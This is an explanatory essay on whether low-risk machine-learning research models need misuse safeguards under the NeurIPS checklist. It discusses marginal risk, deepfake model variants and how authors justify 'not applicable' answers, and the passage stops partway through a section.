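# Do low-risk research models need safeguards when they are released?

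## The conference question about safeguards, and the terms needed to read it

Machine-learning researchers often release the model they built for a paper so that others can check the results or build on them. People can also use released models to do harm, for example by making fake photographs of real people with an image generator or writing fraudulent emails with a language model. Some conferences therefore ask authors what they have done to reduce that danger. At NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the largest in the field), the request is one item in a checklist that every paper must include. Authors answer yes, no or "not applicable" (N/A). Many research models, such as a network that estimates distances from a photograph, have little obvious potential for misuse, so N/A is a tempting answer. It is less clear whether the checklist permits that answer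 when the risk is low but not zero, and whether such a model should have safeguards anyway.

### Models, weights and releases

In this field, a model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that a computer has adjusted during training on data. A small vision model has a few million weights and a large language model can have hundreds of billions, but both are stored in ordinary files. Anyone with the files, the code to run them and a powerful enough computer can use the model.

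Few researchers train a large model from scratch. Most start with a base model, meaning one that somebody else has already released, and train it further on their own data. The result may be a complete new set of weights or an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes what the base model does and is useless without it. An adapter for an image generator might teach it one painter's style or one person's face. The researchers release only the adapter, but users run it together with the base model, which makes it harder to tell which of the two a risk comes from.

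In an open-weight release, researchers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. With most commercial chatbots, the company instead keeps the weights on a server and lets people send requests to it. The company can then refuse some requests, close accounts and replace the model overnight. Researchers who release the weights can't do any of this, because a downloaded copy works without any connection to them and its owner can pass it on. Taking down the original page stops only downloads from that page, and a corrected version reaches only the people who choose to install it. Owners can also change their copies by training them further, adding an adapter or deleting the code that runs a filter. Researchers who want to limit misuse therefore have to take most of their precautions before release.

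A safeguard is any measure the releaser takes to reduce misuse. One example is a usage restriction, a rule in a licence or terms of use that forbids certain uses or users. Another is a safety filter, software that blocks harmful prompts or outputs while the model runs. A third is gated access, which lets people download the model only after they identify themselves, accept terms or get approval. Misuse risk combines how likely people are to use a model to do wrong with how bad the results would be.

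### How NeurIPS came to ask

NeurIPS came to ask about safeguards through a more general concern with the consequences of research. In its *Call For Papers* (2020), it required all authors to include a statement of the potential broader impact of their work, covering good and bad outcomes. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) credit the conference with breaking new ground with this requirement. But in its answers to authors' questions that year, NeurIPS (2020) let authors write that the discussion was not applicable if their work was very theoretical or too general to have a foreseeable application. It also assured them that reviewers would not reject a paper on that section alone.

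The compulsory statement lasted one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), that year's programme chairs, reported that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they wrote about it. The chairs replaced the statement with a checklist covering reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact, and put it in the paper template so that authors would see it while writing. They aimed for "minimal burden on authors" and deliberately let them answer "n/a" to questions that didn't apply "without much additional work".

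The checklist did not at first have a separate question about safeguards. The 2022 version mentioned gated release only as one of several ways to mitigate harm, under the question on negative societal impacts (NeurIPS, 2022). The separate question probably grew out of the Code of Ethics that the conference adopted in April 2023. Bengio, Luccioni and Raji (2023) wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* that the Code informs the checklist. The checklist's guidance also now includes, almost word for word, a sentence from the Code on releasing high-risk models with "necessary safeguards".

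The 2024 NeurIPS template already had the question, in practically the same words as the 2026 template. Published papers from 2023 don't help anyone studying the answers, because NeurIPS (2023) told authors to fill in the checklist on the submission website and did not require it in the final PDFs.

### The question as it stands in 2026

In item 11 of the current 16-item checklist template, NeurIPS (2026) asks whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a "high risk for misuse". Its examples are pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets (collections copied in bulk from the internet). Authors choose an answer and justify it in one or two sentences. NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before review and publishes the final answers with each accepted paper.

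NeurIPS also has a web page of guidelines on the checklist. In the version online in April 2026, item 11 is a somewhat different question.

| | Paper template | Guidelines page |
|---|---|---|
| What a Yes means | The paper describes safeguards | The authors have safeguards in place |
| Scope of the question | Data or models with a high risk for misuse | Models with a high risk for misuse |
| Examples of high risk | Pre-trained language models, image generators, scraped datasets | Pretrained language models |
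| Examples of safeguards | Usage guidelines, access restrictions, safety filters | Usage guidelines, access restrictions |
| Meaning of N/A for this item | The paper "poses no such risks" | No definition |
| Justification | Expected with every answer, N/A included | Optional |

The differences can change an answer. A team that put its image generator behind a request form but never mentioned the form in the paper would correctly answer No under the template's wording and Yes under the web page's. A vision researcher who read only the web page might also conclude that the item is mainly for people who train language models, although the notes under the question tell researchers who release scraped datasets to describe how they avoided releasing unsafe images. Where the two conflict, the template is the better guide, since authors answer its text and readers later see that text beside the answer.

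Neither version defines high risk, and the examples only partly clarify it. If they are categories whose every member is high-risk, then even a tiny language model trained on nursery rhymes qualifies, because it is a pre-trained language model, and its authors must describe safeguards. If the examples only illustrate where high risk tends to occur, authors have to judge whether their own model is high-risk. The second interpretation is more sensible, but the bare list in brackets is compatible with either.

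### What "no such risks" covers

The larger difficulty is that NeurIPS asks about high risk but defines N/A as meaning that the paper poses "no such risks". A model with a real but low risk falls somewhere between the two.

Suppose a group releases a model that outlines the people and objects in a photograph. Somebody could use it as part of a surveillance system, although other tools for the job already exist. The group thinks the risk is low but not zero. If "such risks" means high risks, N/A is correct. If it means any risk of misuse, N/A is false, and the group must choose between Yes and No. To answer Yes, the group would need a safeguard to describe. It has none, so No is true, but that answer looks like an admission of releasing something dangerous without protection.

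The strict interpretation has a fair argument behind it. Elsewhere in the template, N/A usually means that the paper has no experiments, theoretical results or new assets at all. A paper with one small experiment can't answer N/A on experiments, so by analogy, a paper with a small risk shouldn't answer N/A on risk.

Still, reading "such" as "high" is the better choice. The word refers back to the risks in the question, which are high ones. On the strict interpretation, "high" would also exclude almost nothing, because almost any model could conceivably be misused, and nearly every release would fall under a question written for dangerous models. That would be hard to reconcile with the statement in the same guidance that many papers do not require safeguards. So the group with the outlining model can answer N/A, but it cannot treat that answer as a report that no risk exists.

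The general instructions at the top of the NeurIPS checklist complicate this further by giving N/A two meanings, "Not Applicable" and "Not Available", the second for cases where the relevant information is missing. That is harmless for an item on error bars or licences, but for safeguards it would let authors who had never considered misuse truthfully answer N/A, because they had no information about it. The more specific definition under item 11 ought to prevail, but an N/A in the published checklist doesn't show whether the paper releases nothing, the model has no plausible misuse, the authors considered the risk and judged it low, or nobody looked at the risk. Readers can tell these apart only from the justification, which is a good reason to follow the template and write one.

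### What hangs on the answer, and what the Code asks regardless

NeurIPS puts little pressure on authors to provide safeguards. It acknowledges in the template that effective safeguards are hard to provide and asks for a "best faith effort". Answering No or N/A is generally not grounds for rejection, though reviewers use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation.

Ethics review has more force. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook for the main track, reviewers can flag a paper for possible violations of the Code of Ethics, and ethics reviewers then comment on it. Ethics reviewers cannot reject the paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases, and the penalties for a violation include revoking a paper's publication status. One of the handbook's examples of a clear ethics concern is a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method, meaning its potential for harmful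 as well as legitimate use. Reviewers then decide whether to ask for a revision or reject the paper.

Item 10, on broader impacts, therefore still applies to authors who answer N/A on safeguards. Its notes tell authors to point out any "direct path" to a negative application. For example, they should mention that a better image generator could be used to make deepfakes for disinformation, but they need not mention that a generic method for training neural networks might also speed up deepfakes. This is the closest the checklist comes to a working threshold, but it covers what authors should discuss, not when a risk is high enough to need safeguards.

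The Code of Ethics bears more directly on low-risk releases because some of its provisions apply to every model. NeurIPS tells authors who release any data or model to provide a licence that includes its intended use and limitations, "in order to prevent misuse or inappropriate use". Authors should also document every model or dataset through a structured template, a standard form with set headings. The provision on safeguards applies only to models with a high risk for misuse or dual use. Authors should release those with safeguards that allow controlled use, for example by making users adhere to a code of conduct before they get access.

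Item 9 of the checklist applies these provisions to each paper by asking whether the research conforms to the Code "in every respect". Authors who answer Yes to item 9 and N/A to item 11 have still vouched for a licence with a stated purpose and limits. Such a licence is a safeguard in the ordinary sense, though a mild one. Under the conference's own rules, then, authors who release a low-risk model don't have to control who uses it or how, but they still have to say what it is for.

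Common practice may not fully match this provision. The MIT licence, a common choice for research code, permits use for any purpose and contains no statement of intended use. In the Code's reading list, NeurIPS recommends both a guide to ordinary open-source licences and a paper on licences that restrict users' behaviour, but it does not make clear whether an ordinary licence is enough. Authors who choose an ordinary licence could state the intended use and limits in the model's documentation, which would serve the provision's purpose without meeting its exact wording.

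The Code also encourages authors to make weights and code accessible so that outsiders can examine them. Gated access need not conflict with this, because NeurIPS accepts in its notes on reproducibility that authors may limit access to a closed model to registered users, provided other researchers have some way to check the results.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences cover language technology, handles low risk differently, because its checklist question about risks has no threshold. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system behind those conferences, asks all submitting authors whether they discussed "any potential risks" of the work. It also asks authors who create models or data whether they specify the intended use. The checklist draws heavily on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025)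 announced the rule under which ACL conferences have begun, since 2025, to print the answers as an appendix to each paper.

The group with the outlining model could easily do this by writing two sentences about surveillance, answering Yes and giving the section number. The ACL question is clearer because it requires less. ACL Rolling Review suggests that authors explain how they could safeguard their systems against misuse, but they can answer Yes if they describe a serious risk, even if they do nothing to reduce it.

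## What makes the risk of misuse low

NeurIPS does not define high risk, so authors have to decide for themselves whether their model's risk is low. They can conclude that it is low on several grounds, some much easier to defend than others.

### Misuse and other kinds of harm

The risk of a misuse is its likelihood times its severity, and a model's total risk is the sum over all the kinds of misuse it allows. Nobody can put reliable numbers on this for a typical research model, but the formula still shows that an unlikely misuse can matter if the harm would be severe, and that a minor one can matter if thousands of people would attempt it.

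Models also cause harm without being misused. A robot may have an accident, such as driving through a glass door that its depth estimator missed. A face matcher that makes more errors on darker skin is biased. An image model that reproduces a private photograph from its training data violates someone's privacy, even if the user asked for something innocent. A privacy violation can also be misuse, as when someone deliberately extracts that photograph.

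The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats misuse and accidents as separate risks of open weights. It was written for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, makes a similar division and adds a category for effects on society as a whole, such as those on jobs.

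The checklist separates misuse from other kinds of harm. In its notes on broader impacts (item 10), NeurIPS tells authors to consider harm from technology that works as intended, from technology that gives incorrect results, and from misuse. The safeguards question (item 11) covers only misuse. A network that sometimes overlooks tumours could be dangerous in a hospital and still have a low misuse risk. Authors who have tested their model carefully and licensed all their data still haven't addressed misuse.

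### Four claims behind "low risk"

Calling a model's misuse risk low could mean that the model cannot do anything harmful, that few people would want to misuse it, that the harm would be small, or that people can already do the same harm without it.

The easiest claim to support is that a model cannot do the harmful thing. A network that sorts telescope images of galaxies into ten shapes can output only one of ten labels, so nobody can use it to fake a photograph. Authors can check this from the model's design. The main difficulty is that other people may change the model, which I discuss at the end of the section because it needs separate evidence.

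Claims about what people want to do with a model are weaker, because they are guesses about strangers. Researchers mostly know other researchers, few of whom have any interest in harassing a former partner. In a survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2% of more than 16,000 respondents in ten countries said that somebody had made intimate images of them without consent. That is roughly 350 people, and a researcher could easily know none of them.

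It is also hard to show that the harm would be small. According to the same safety report, systematic data on AI-enabled fraud and abuse is lacking, partly because victims and institutions are too embarrassed to report it. Researchers who release weights are in an even worse position because they don't see how anyone uses their model. Not having heard of serious harm is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

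The risk of misuse is the product of how capable a model is of harm, how many people want to misuse it, and how bad the consequences would be, so authors only need to establish that one of these is very low. A galaxy classifier can do so little harm that nobody has to estimate how many people would like to abuse it. But if a model is somewhat capable of harm, some users are interested in misusing it, and the consequences would be moderately bad, the risk may not be low.

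### What a release adds

The claim that people can already do the harm without the model is about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose people use existing tools to commit 1,000 frauds of some kind each year, and would commit 1,030 if a new model were released. The model's marginal risk is the 30 additional frauds a year. Withholding the model would not prevent the other 1,000. Marginal risk can be negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers.

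The idea came into the debate over open-weight models largely through Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Foundation models are large models that others adapt to many tasks. The paper adapts a method from computer security, where analysts describe a specific attacker before they discuss defences, and sets out six steps for each kind of misuse:

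1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given the previous two steps.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

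Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases, with opposite results.

| | Finding flaws in software automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, alone or with state backing | Individuals and online groups, who target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have used automated tools for years | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
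| Existing defences | Defenders search for flaws first and pay outsiders to report them | Platforms take down known images, but the software is already widespread |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open-weight models | Non-experts can now do it easily; several real incidents |
| Ease of further defence | Good, since defenders have better access to their own systems | Poor, since the models run on phones and laptops |
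| Main assumption | Defenders keep better tools than attackers, and use them | People will go on misusing models that are already out |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The intimate-image case shows that a model can add to the risk even when the misuse was already possible. People had been making such images with Photoshop for over a decade, but open-weight generators still added a great deal because they removed the need for skill. Authors who rely on existing alternatives therefore have to compare the cost, skill, speed and quality of the old way and the new way.

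The low 2024 rating for software flaws has held up less well. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents find previously unknown flaws, and that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in real attacks. These findings don't show how much a particular open-weight model adds to the risk, but the 2024 rating can't be reused today without reassessment.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied their six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. They said this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show an added risk. A lack of good studies does not show that the added risk is low either, because it means that nobody has measured it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still listed the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear.

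How much risk a release adds depends largely on what it is compared with. The alternative might be to publish no model, or to keep the weights on a server, where the researchers can still block users. But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that keeping the weights on a server is safe, since users get around safeguards there too.

A research group can run a short version of the six steps in an afternoon. For example, the group from the previous section has a model that outlines people and objects in photographs. Somebody could use it to build an unlawful surveillance system, but that person can already download similar models. If the new model scores two points higher on a benchmark at the same speed, it probably adds very little to what they can do. If it is no more accurate but runs on a cheap camera where earlier models needed a server, it adds more, because the system's builder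 wants to use cheap cameras.

Authors get papers accepted by showing that their model does something earlier models could not. If they say this in the abstract and then say in the checklist that the model gives a misuser nothing new, they should be able to explain how both statements can be true. Often both are, because the advance is of no use to a misuser.

Even a well-supported estimate of marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues note that their method has no step for weighing the risk against the benefits of release, and that it covers only the kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of.

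### Small increases add up

The main objection to relying on marginal risk is that small increases can add up to a large one. Bengio and colleagues point out that this can happen even if the marginal risk of each release appears acceptable.

For example, suppose that people commit 1,000 frauds a year and that each of ten successive releases raises the current level by 3% (these numbers are invented). After the tenth release, the level is 1,000 × 1.03¹⁰, or about 1,344. That is an increase of 34% rather than 30% because the increases compound. But the tenth team compares its model with a world that already contains the other nine, so it truthfully reports an increase of 3%. At this rate, the number of frauds doubles after 24 releases, though no team reports an increase of more than 3%.

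The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compares this to a frog that stays in slowly heating water, and proposes setting a tolerable level of total risk first, then measuring each release against it. With a limit of 20% above the starting level, the seventh release in the example would be the first to exceed it. This protects the public but is hard on the seventh team, whose model is no worse than the first team's. Someone must also set the limit and track the total, which no single research group can do.

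I think the objection is correct but applies less widely than the arithmetic suggests, because it assumes that every release adds risk. Often, once one good outlining model is available, nine more of similar quality may add almost none, since a misuser needs only one. Risk accumulates when each model is cheaper, better or easier to use than the last, as image generators have been, though defences can also improve in the meantime. An author who claims a small marginal risk should therefore say whether the model is similar to existing ones or part of a series of improvements, and in the second case should consider the risk from later models too.

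### Testing the "direct path"

Researchers can roughly judge the risk of misuse by whether their work has a "direct path" to a harmful use, a phrase from NeurIPS's notes on broader impacts. According to NeurIPS, a better image generator has a direct path to deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people), but a generic optimisation method does not.

Both verdicts seem right. Someone who wants a fake photograph can take the image generator and use it the same day. With the optimisation method, they would still have to choose a model, collect data and train it, and the method would help equally with everything else people train networks to do. So a path to misuse is direct if the misuser needs little beyond the released work.

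A model can have a direct path to misuse and still pose little risk. A cartoon generator can be used directly to make annoying spam, but the harm is trivial. The hundredth image generator of the same quality can be used directly to make deepfakes, but it may add almost nothing to what the other ninety-nine can do. The test is good at picking out models whose authors should stop and think. To find out whether the risk is low, they have to go back to the four claims, which is harder for models that process or depict people.

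A face-recognition encoder turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, and two photographs of the same person give similar lists. A user can identify a passer-by by comparing the list from a street camera with lists from a collection of named photographs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that people use such algorithms for harmless purposes, like tagging friends in pictures, but that some governments could use them for repression. The encoder is clearly capable of this harmful use, some people clearly want to use it that way, and a dissident whom the police identify at a protest may suffer badly. The only remaining argument for low risk is the marginal claim, that releasing the encoder adds little to what people can already do. This may well hold for an encoder that matches the accuracy of freely available ones, but it is much less convincing if the paper's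 contribution is to recognise people in masks or in blurry footage.

Talking-head animators turn one photograph and a sound recording into a video in which the person appears to speak the words, which is a very direct path to misuse. Bengio and colleagues describe scammers who impersonate executives or relatives with cloned voices and deepfakes, including cases in which executives authorised transfers of millions. Authors can argue with some justification that their videos still look artificial, since the same report finds that people detect combined video, audio and text more easily than text or audio alone. But in one study it cites, warning labels raised people's accuracy at spotting AI-generated videos only from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most viewers missed the fakes even with help. I would not call this risk low without evidence about what the particular model adds.

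A person tracker is the most difficult of the three. It follows each person through a video under an arbitrary label, such as "person 14", without identifying anyone. City planners use trackers to see how crowds move through a square, but *Vision-Based People Counting and Tracking for Urban Environments*, a paper about this kind of work, lists unauthorised surveillance among the risks, along with breaches of confidentiality, discrimination and weak protection of personal data. A tracker's user needs a second program to attach names to the labels, so misuse takes slightly more steps than with the encoder. It still takes few, and there is evidence that plenty of people have taken similar ones.

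### From vision papers to surveillance patents

Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues studied the links between computer-vision research and surveillance patents in *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Nature, 2025). They examined more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, a leading conference in the field, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. According to the publisher's summary in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, the number of papers that fed into surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans.

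The study also found that papers often refer to people as "objects". This affects how authors judge their own models, because a group that thinks of its work as object tracking may never ask which people it tracks. Abeba Birhane, one of the study's authors, said in a statement from Trinity College Dublin that the usual story is that only a small portion of the field is harmful, whereas the study found surveillance to be pervasive and normal.

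The numbers support a narrower conclusion than that. Extracting data about humans is a broad category that presumably includes networks that detect pedestrians so that cars can brake. The conference grew much larger over those decades, so part of the fivefold rise probably comes from the field's growth. A patent may cite a paper only as background, and many patents never become products. The study also counts papers rather than released weights, and does not estimate how much surveillance would have happened without them.

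Companies have been applying for patents on surveillance uses of person trackers for decades, which undermines the claim that nobody would want to use a tracker this way. It is also unclear whether surveillance is misuse. A shop that follows its customers from shelf to shelf is using the tracker as its designers intended, and may be within the law. Authors who count this as intended use can sincerely call the risk of misuse low and still have contributed to something that many people object to. They should therefore say which uses they regard as wrong, because readers can't disagree with that judgement if the authors write only that the risk is low.

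### The model as others may change it

The claims so far are about models as released. But others can modify a model whose weights are open, so Tse and colleagues argue that developers should assess the most harmful version that a capable outsider could derive from the weights. They apply this even to models they would clear for full release, and require that the risk from modified versions be acceptable too.

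The number of people able to modify a model is a poor guide to the number able to misuse the modified version. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's, but point out that these groups don't act in isolation. If one skilled person removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, everyone else can download it.

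The principle should apply only when the released weights make a harmful version substantially easier to build than the alternatives do, which is the marginal risk test applied to the modified model. With enough data and computing power, somebody could retrain the galaxy classifier to recognise faces, as they could almost any vision network. It would be absurd to call the classifier a face-recognition risk for that reason, because the same person could start from a much better model, or from none, with about the same effort.

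Image generators can be modified for misuse after they are released. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched the model-sharing websites Civitai and Hugging Face for versions modified to produce pictures of identifiable people. They read the models' names, tags and descriptions, but for ethical reasons they did not generate any images.

One study found 34,439 image-model variants on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", almost all of which were meant to produce realistic images of a real person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. About 80% were adapters. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted individual women, mostly actors and musicians; one depicted a man and two depicted groups. Some people depicted in the full set were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

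The researchers then labelled 15,349 variants of two popular families of open-weight image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, across both sites. They classed about 2,080 as deepfake models, 96% of which depicted women. Deepfake models made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants. Nearly all were on Civitai, with fewer than 200 on Hugging Face. The researchers found no mention of the depicted people's consent.

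About 2,800 users had posted a "Celebrity" variant. Half of them had posted only one, while one user had posted 975. Together, these few thousand uploaders supplied millions of downloads, which fits the argument about skilled people and everyone else.

These counts probably understate the whole problem, because the study covered only public files, and people who make the worst material tend to share it privately. Other sources of error could make the counts too high or too low. Download counts don't measure how many images people made, or how many of those were sexual. Of the "Celebrity" variants, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and far fewer had explicit tags, though users may have avoided explicit tags because Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people. The study also depends on uploaders tagging their files accurately, and may count a variant twice if it appeared on both sites.

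A new model may add risk even when similar models are already available. Uploads of "Celebrity" variants jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and by December 44% of new Flux adapters on Civitai were deepfake models. Stable Diffusion had been available for two years by then, so someone considering only the existing alternatives would have expected little change. Hawkins and colleagues think Flux's better quality and easier adaptation made the difference. The timing supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, since some uploaders may just have been remaking old variants for the new generator.

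Being behind the leading companies does not by itself make an image model's risk of misuse low. Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures, such as simplified evaluation, for open-weight models well behind the most capable models of the day. This is reasonable for harms that require a very capable model, such as help with a biological weapon. But a much less capable model can make a degrading picture of a classmate, and some of the generators that can do this were already small enough in 2024 to run on a phone.

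## When "not applicable" is a reasonable answer

Authors who judge their model's risk of misuse to be low still have to justify an N/A on the NeurIPS checklist in one or two sentences. In six papers from 2026 with completed checklists, the authors all answered N/A on safeguards, but for different reasons. Three of the papers present models that make videos of people, two modify vision-language models (which answer questions about images), and one protects photographs from video generators. The six papers aren't a representative sample, so they don't show how often authors give each reason.

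A reason can't show that a release is low-risk if it would be just as true of a plainly harmful release. The table applies this test to seven reasons. The six papers don't rely on two of them, harmless output and poor quality, but other authors might.

| Reason for N/A | A harmful release that the reason would also fit | Does it support N/A? |
|---|---|---|
| We release nothing | None | Yes, as long as it stays true |
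| The output is harmless | A face-recognition encoder, if "harmless" only means that it outputs numbers | Yes, if the authors have considered what other tools can do with the output |
| We only changed a public model | An adapter that teaches an image generator a real person's face | Only if the change adds no harmful ability |
| The training data were public | An image generator trained on photographs from the open web | No |
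| The model is too weak to abuse | An old image generator that can still make a degrading picture of a classmate | Only if it is too weak for the least demanding misuse |
| The work is defensive | A face-swapping model released to help others train deepfake detectors | No |
| The model is not high-risk (no reason given) | Any | No |

### Releasing nothing

The safeguards question covers only released data and models, so a team that releases neither can answer N/A, no matter how dangerous its model would be if released.

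In *FaithfulFaces*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a model that uses one photograph of a face and a written description to make a video of that person doing something, such as boxing. They report that it keeps the face recognisable better than Kling, a popular commercial tool, when the person turns or covers part of their face. Such a model could be used directly to make deepfakes. But they justify answering N/A by stating that they "do not publicly release the training dataset or trained model weights" and don't offer a public service for running the model. That is a sound reason, and they also point readers to an appendix on misuse.

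The team's promise to publish its code once the paper is accepted complicates this answer. Code without weights is much less useful to someone who wants to misuse the model, because they would have to obtain suitable videos and train it themselves. Here, access to the video dataset requires an application and review. However, the base model is public, and the team trained only an adapter and a component that represents the face. If the team released those trained parts with the code, "not applicable" would no longer be correct.

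Navard and Lim (2026) gave almost the same reason in *Loki*, their paper on a portrait animator. Loki makes the person in a photograph copy the expressions and head movements of another person in a video. They wrote that they release no models, code or data at submission, but plan to release code and weights after acceptance, with terms of use that prohibit "non-consensual or deceptive content".

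Authors who plan to release weights after submission can correctly answer N/A when they submit the paper, but they should change it to Yes in the final version, when they can describe the terms that come with the weights. People may read the published checklist for years, and a reader who sees "no models are released" next to a download link will reasonably be confused. The change takes no extra work, since the authors have already written the description.

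A promise of future terms also isn't a safeguard yet. The template in effect asks about safeguards that authors "have put in place", so answering Yes for Loki at submission would have been premature. Yes becomes correct when the weights are released with the terms.

### Harmless output

Some models don't need safeguards against misuse because their output can't be used to cause the harms in question. For example, a model might take a microscope image of a tumour and predict how the tissue would look if the laboratory had stained it for another protein. Nobody can use this to impersonate someone or write a fraudulent email. A wrong prediction could mislead a doctor, but that would be an error rather than misuse. Like the galaxy classifier in the previous section, this model can't be used for those harms, and its authors can say so in one sentence.

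"Not applicable" is harder to justify for a model whose output is one step away from something harmful. Suppose a model takes speech as input and predicts how the points on a 3D face should move. The result looks like a grey mask talking, which won't fool anyone, and the authors answer N/A because the model doesn't make realistic images.

But other software can turn the mask into a realistic video. Loki works from FLAME, a standard 3D face model that uses separate sets of numbers for shape, expression and pose. Navard and Lim combine the face shape from the photograph with the expression and pose from the video, and their image generator produces the person in the photograph with the new expression. Someone misusing the speech model could run a recording through it, convert the movements into FLAME's numbers, and pass them to an animator of this kind to make a video in which a real person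 appears to say the recorded words.

N/A may still be right for the speech model, but for a different reason. Navard and Lim compare Loki with three systems that animate a photograph directly from speech, and all three have publicly released weights. A misuser has little reason to chain several tools together when one existing tool does the whole job. The N/A answer should therefore state both that the speech model doesn't produce realistic video and that people who want such video can already make it more easily without the model. If the model's lip movements are far more convincing than those of existing tools, the second fact no longer does much to justify N/A.

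### Changing a public model

Whether "not applicable" is a reasonable answer for a modified public model depends on what the modification lets people do. Most research groups start from somebody else's model, so "we only modified a public model" is a natural reason to give. But that is also true of nearly everything on the model-sharing sites, including the celebrity variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted.

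Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, studied why vision-language models often do worse on a question shown as a picture of text than on the same question in ordinary text. On a set of school mathematics problems, some models' accuracy fell by more than 60 percentage points. Most of the models wrote answers between 8.6 and 85 times shorter and skipped the step-by-step working; misreading the picture was not the main cause. The researchers closed the gap in two open-source models by having each solve the problems in text form, then training it to give its own worked solutions when it saw the problems as pictures.

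They released the resulting adapters and answered N/A because these are "lightweight modifications to existing public models" and create no new ways to misuse those models. Being lightweight doesn't justify the answer, since an adapter that puts a classmate's face into an image generator is lightweight too. The claim about misuse is a good reason, and it is plausible. Anyone who wants the model to reason about a text can already type it in, so better reasoning about pictures of text gives very little to someone who wants to misuse the model.

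One gap in the argument is that further training can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, even if the training data are harmless. Sun and colleagues used seven benchmarks that measure knowledge, mathematics, coding and reading comprehension. A model could do equally well on all of them before and after training and still refuse fewer harmful requests. Ideally, a team claiming that there are no new ways to misuse its model would compare refusals too, which is a small experiment compared with those in the paper.

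*LSVD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also deals with public vision-language models, but presents a way to run them more efficiently. The method replaces large tables of weights with products of smaller ones, keeping the parts that matter most for the model's performance, and stores the numbers less precisely. Models compressed this way generate text more than twice as fast as those compressed with an earlier method. In one test on three models, average accuracy fell only from 70.3% to 68.9%.

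They justify N/A by saying that the paper proposes "a compression method evaluated on existing public models" and that users should follow the original models' licences. A stronger reason, given elsewhere in the checklist, is that they release no new models. The method also resembles the generic training algorithm that NeurIPS gives as an example of work with no direct path to misuse. If they had released compressed weights, they would have needed to say more, because telling users to follow the original licence doesn't show that the compressed model has any safeguards.

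The two teams answered the question on broader impacts differently. In the LSVD paper, Wang and colleagues answered Yes and acknowledged that more efficient models may make misuse easier. This is consistent with their N/A on safeguards, because a method can slightly help misusers without being a high-risk release. Sun and colleagues answered N/A on broader impacts as well, because the work adds no directly harmful capabilities. But NeurIPS defines N/A on that question as no societal impact, and they say in the same answer that the work benefits accessibility. By that definition, they should have answered Yes, with one sentence on benefits and one on possible harms.

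### When the public model is an image generator

The argument that small changes don't need new safeguards is weakest for image generators, because a general improvement also improves harmful pictures. *SCALE* (Hur, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method for existing generators, including Stable Diffusion v1.5. These generators usually run twice at each step, once with the user's prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference to get a clearer picture. The method trains the generator by comparing its images with real ones, so that it learns to produce good pictures with one run per step, which halves the computation needed to make an image.

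A team that improves weights in this way and then releases them could give any of the three answers, depending on what it counts as a safeguard and what it counts as a risk.

A team that speeds up an existing public image generator might answer N/A because it only modified the model. The change makes all pictures faster to generate, and perhaps better, including fake photographs of real people. The team could reasonably argue that the extra speed matters little, since a misuser can already make a fake photograph in seconds with the original model, but this argument doesn't address quality. NeurIPS also names image generators as an example of high risk, so the team would have to explain why its generator is an exception.

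A team that releases a modified model might answer Yes and cite the base model's safeguards. That answer is correct only if those safeguards still apply to the file people download from the team. Licence terms can carry over to modified versions, but a safety filter is often separate software, so the new weights may come without it. Even if the filter is included, it may not work.

If the team has added no safeguards and hasn't checked which existing ones carry over, the accurate answer is No. So two teams with nearly identical releases could publish different answers, and a reader couldn't tell from the answers alone which release was better protected.

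### Public data and weak models

In *LLM Is a Good Conditioner*, Liu and Gan (2026) built a model that needs only a written sentence and one picture of a signer to make a video of that person signing the sentence. To justify answering N/A, they first state that they trained the weights "solely on publicly available datasets".

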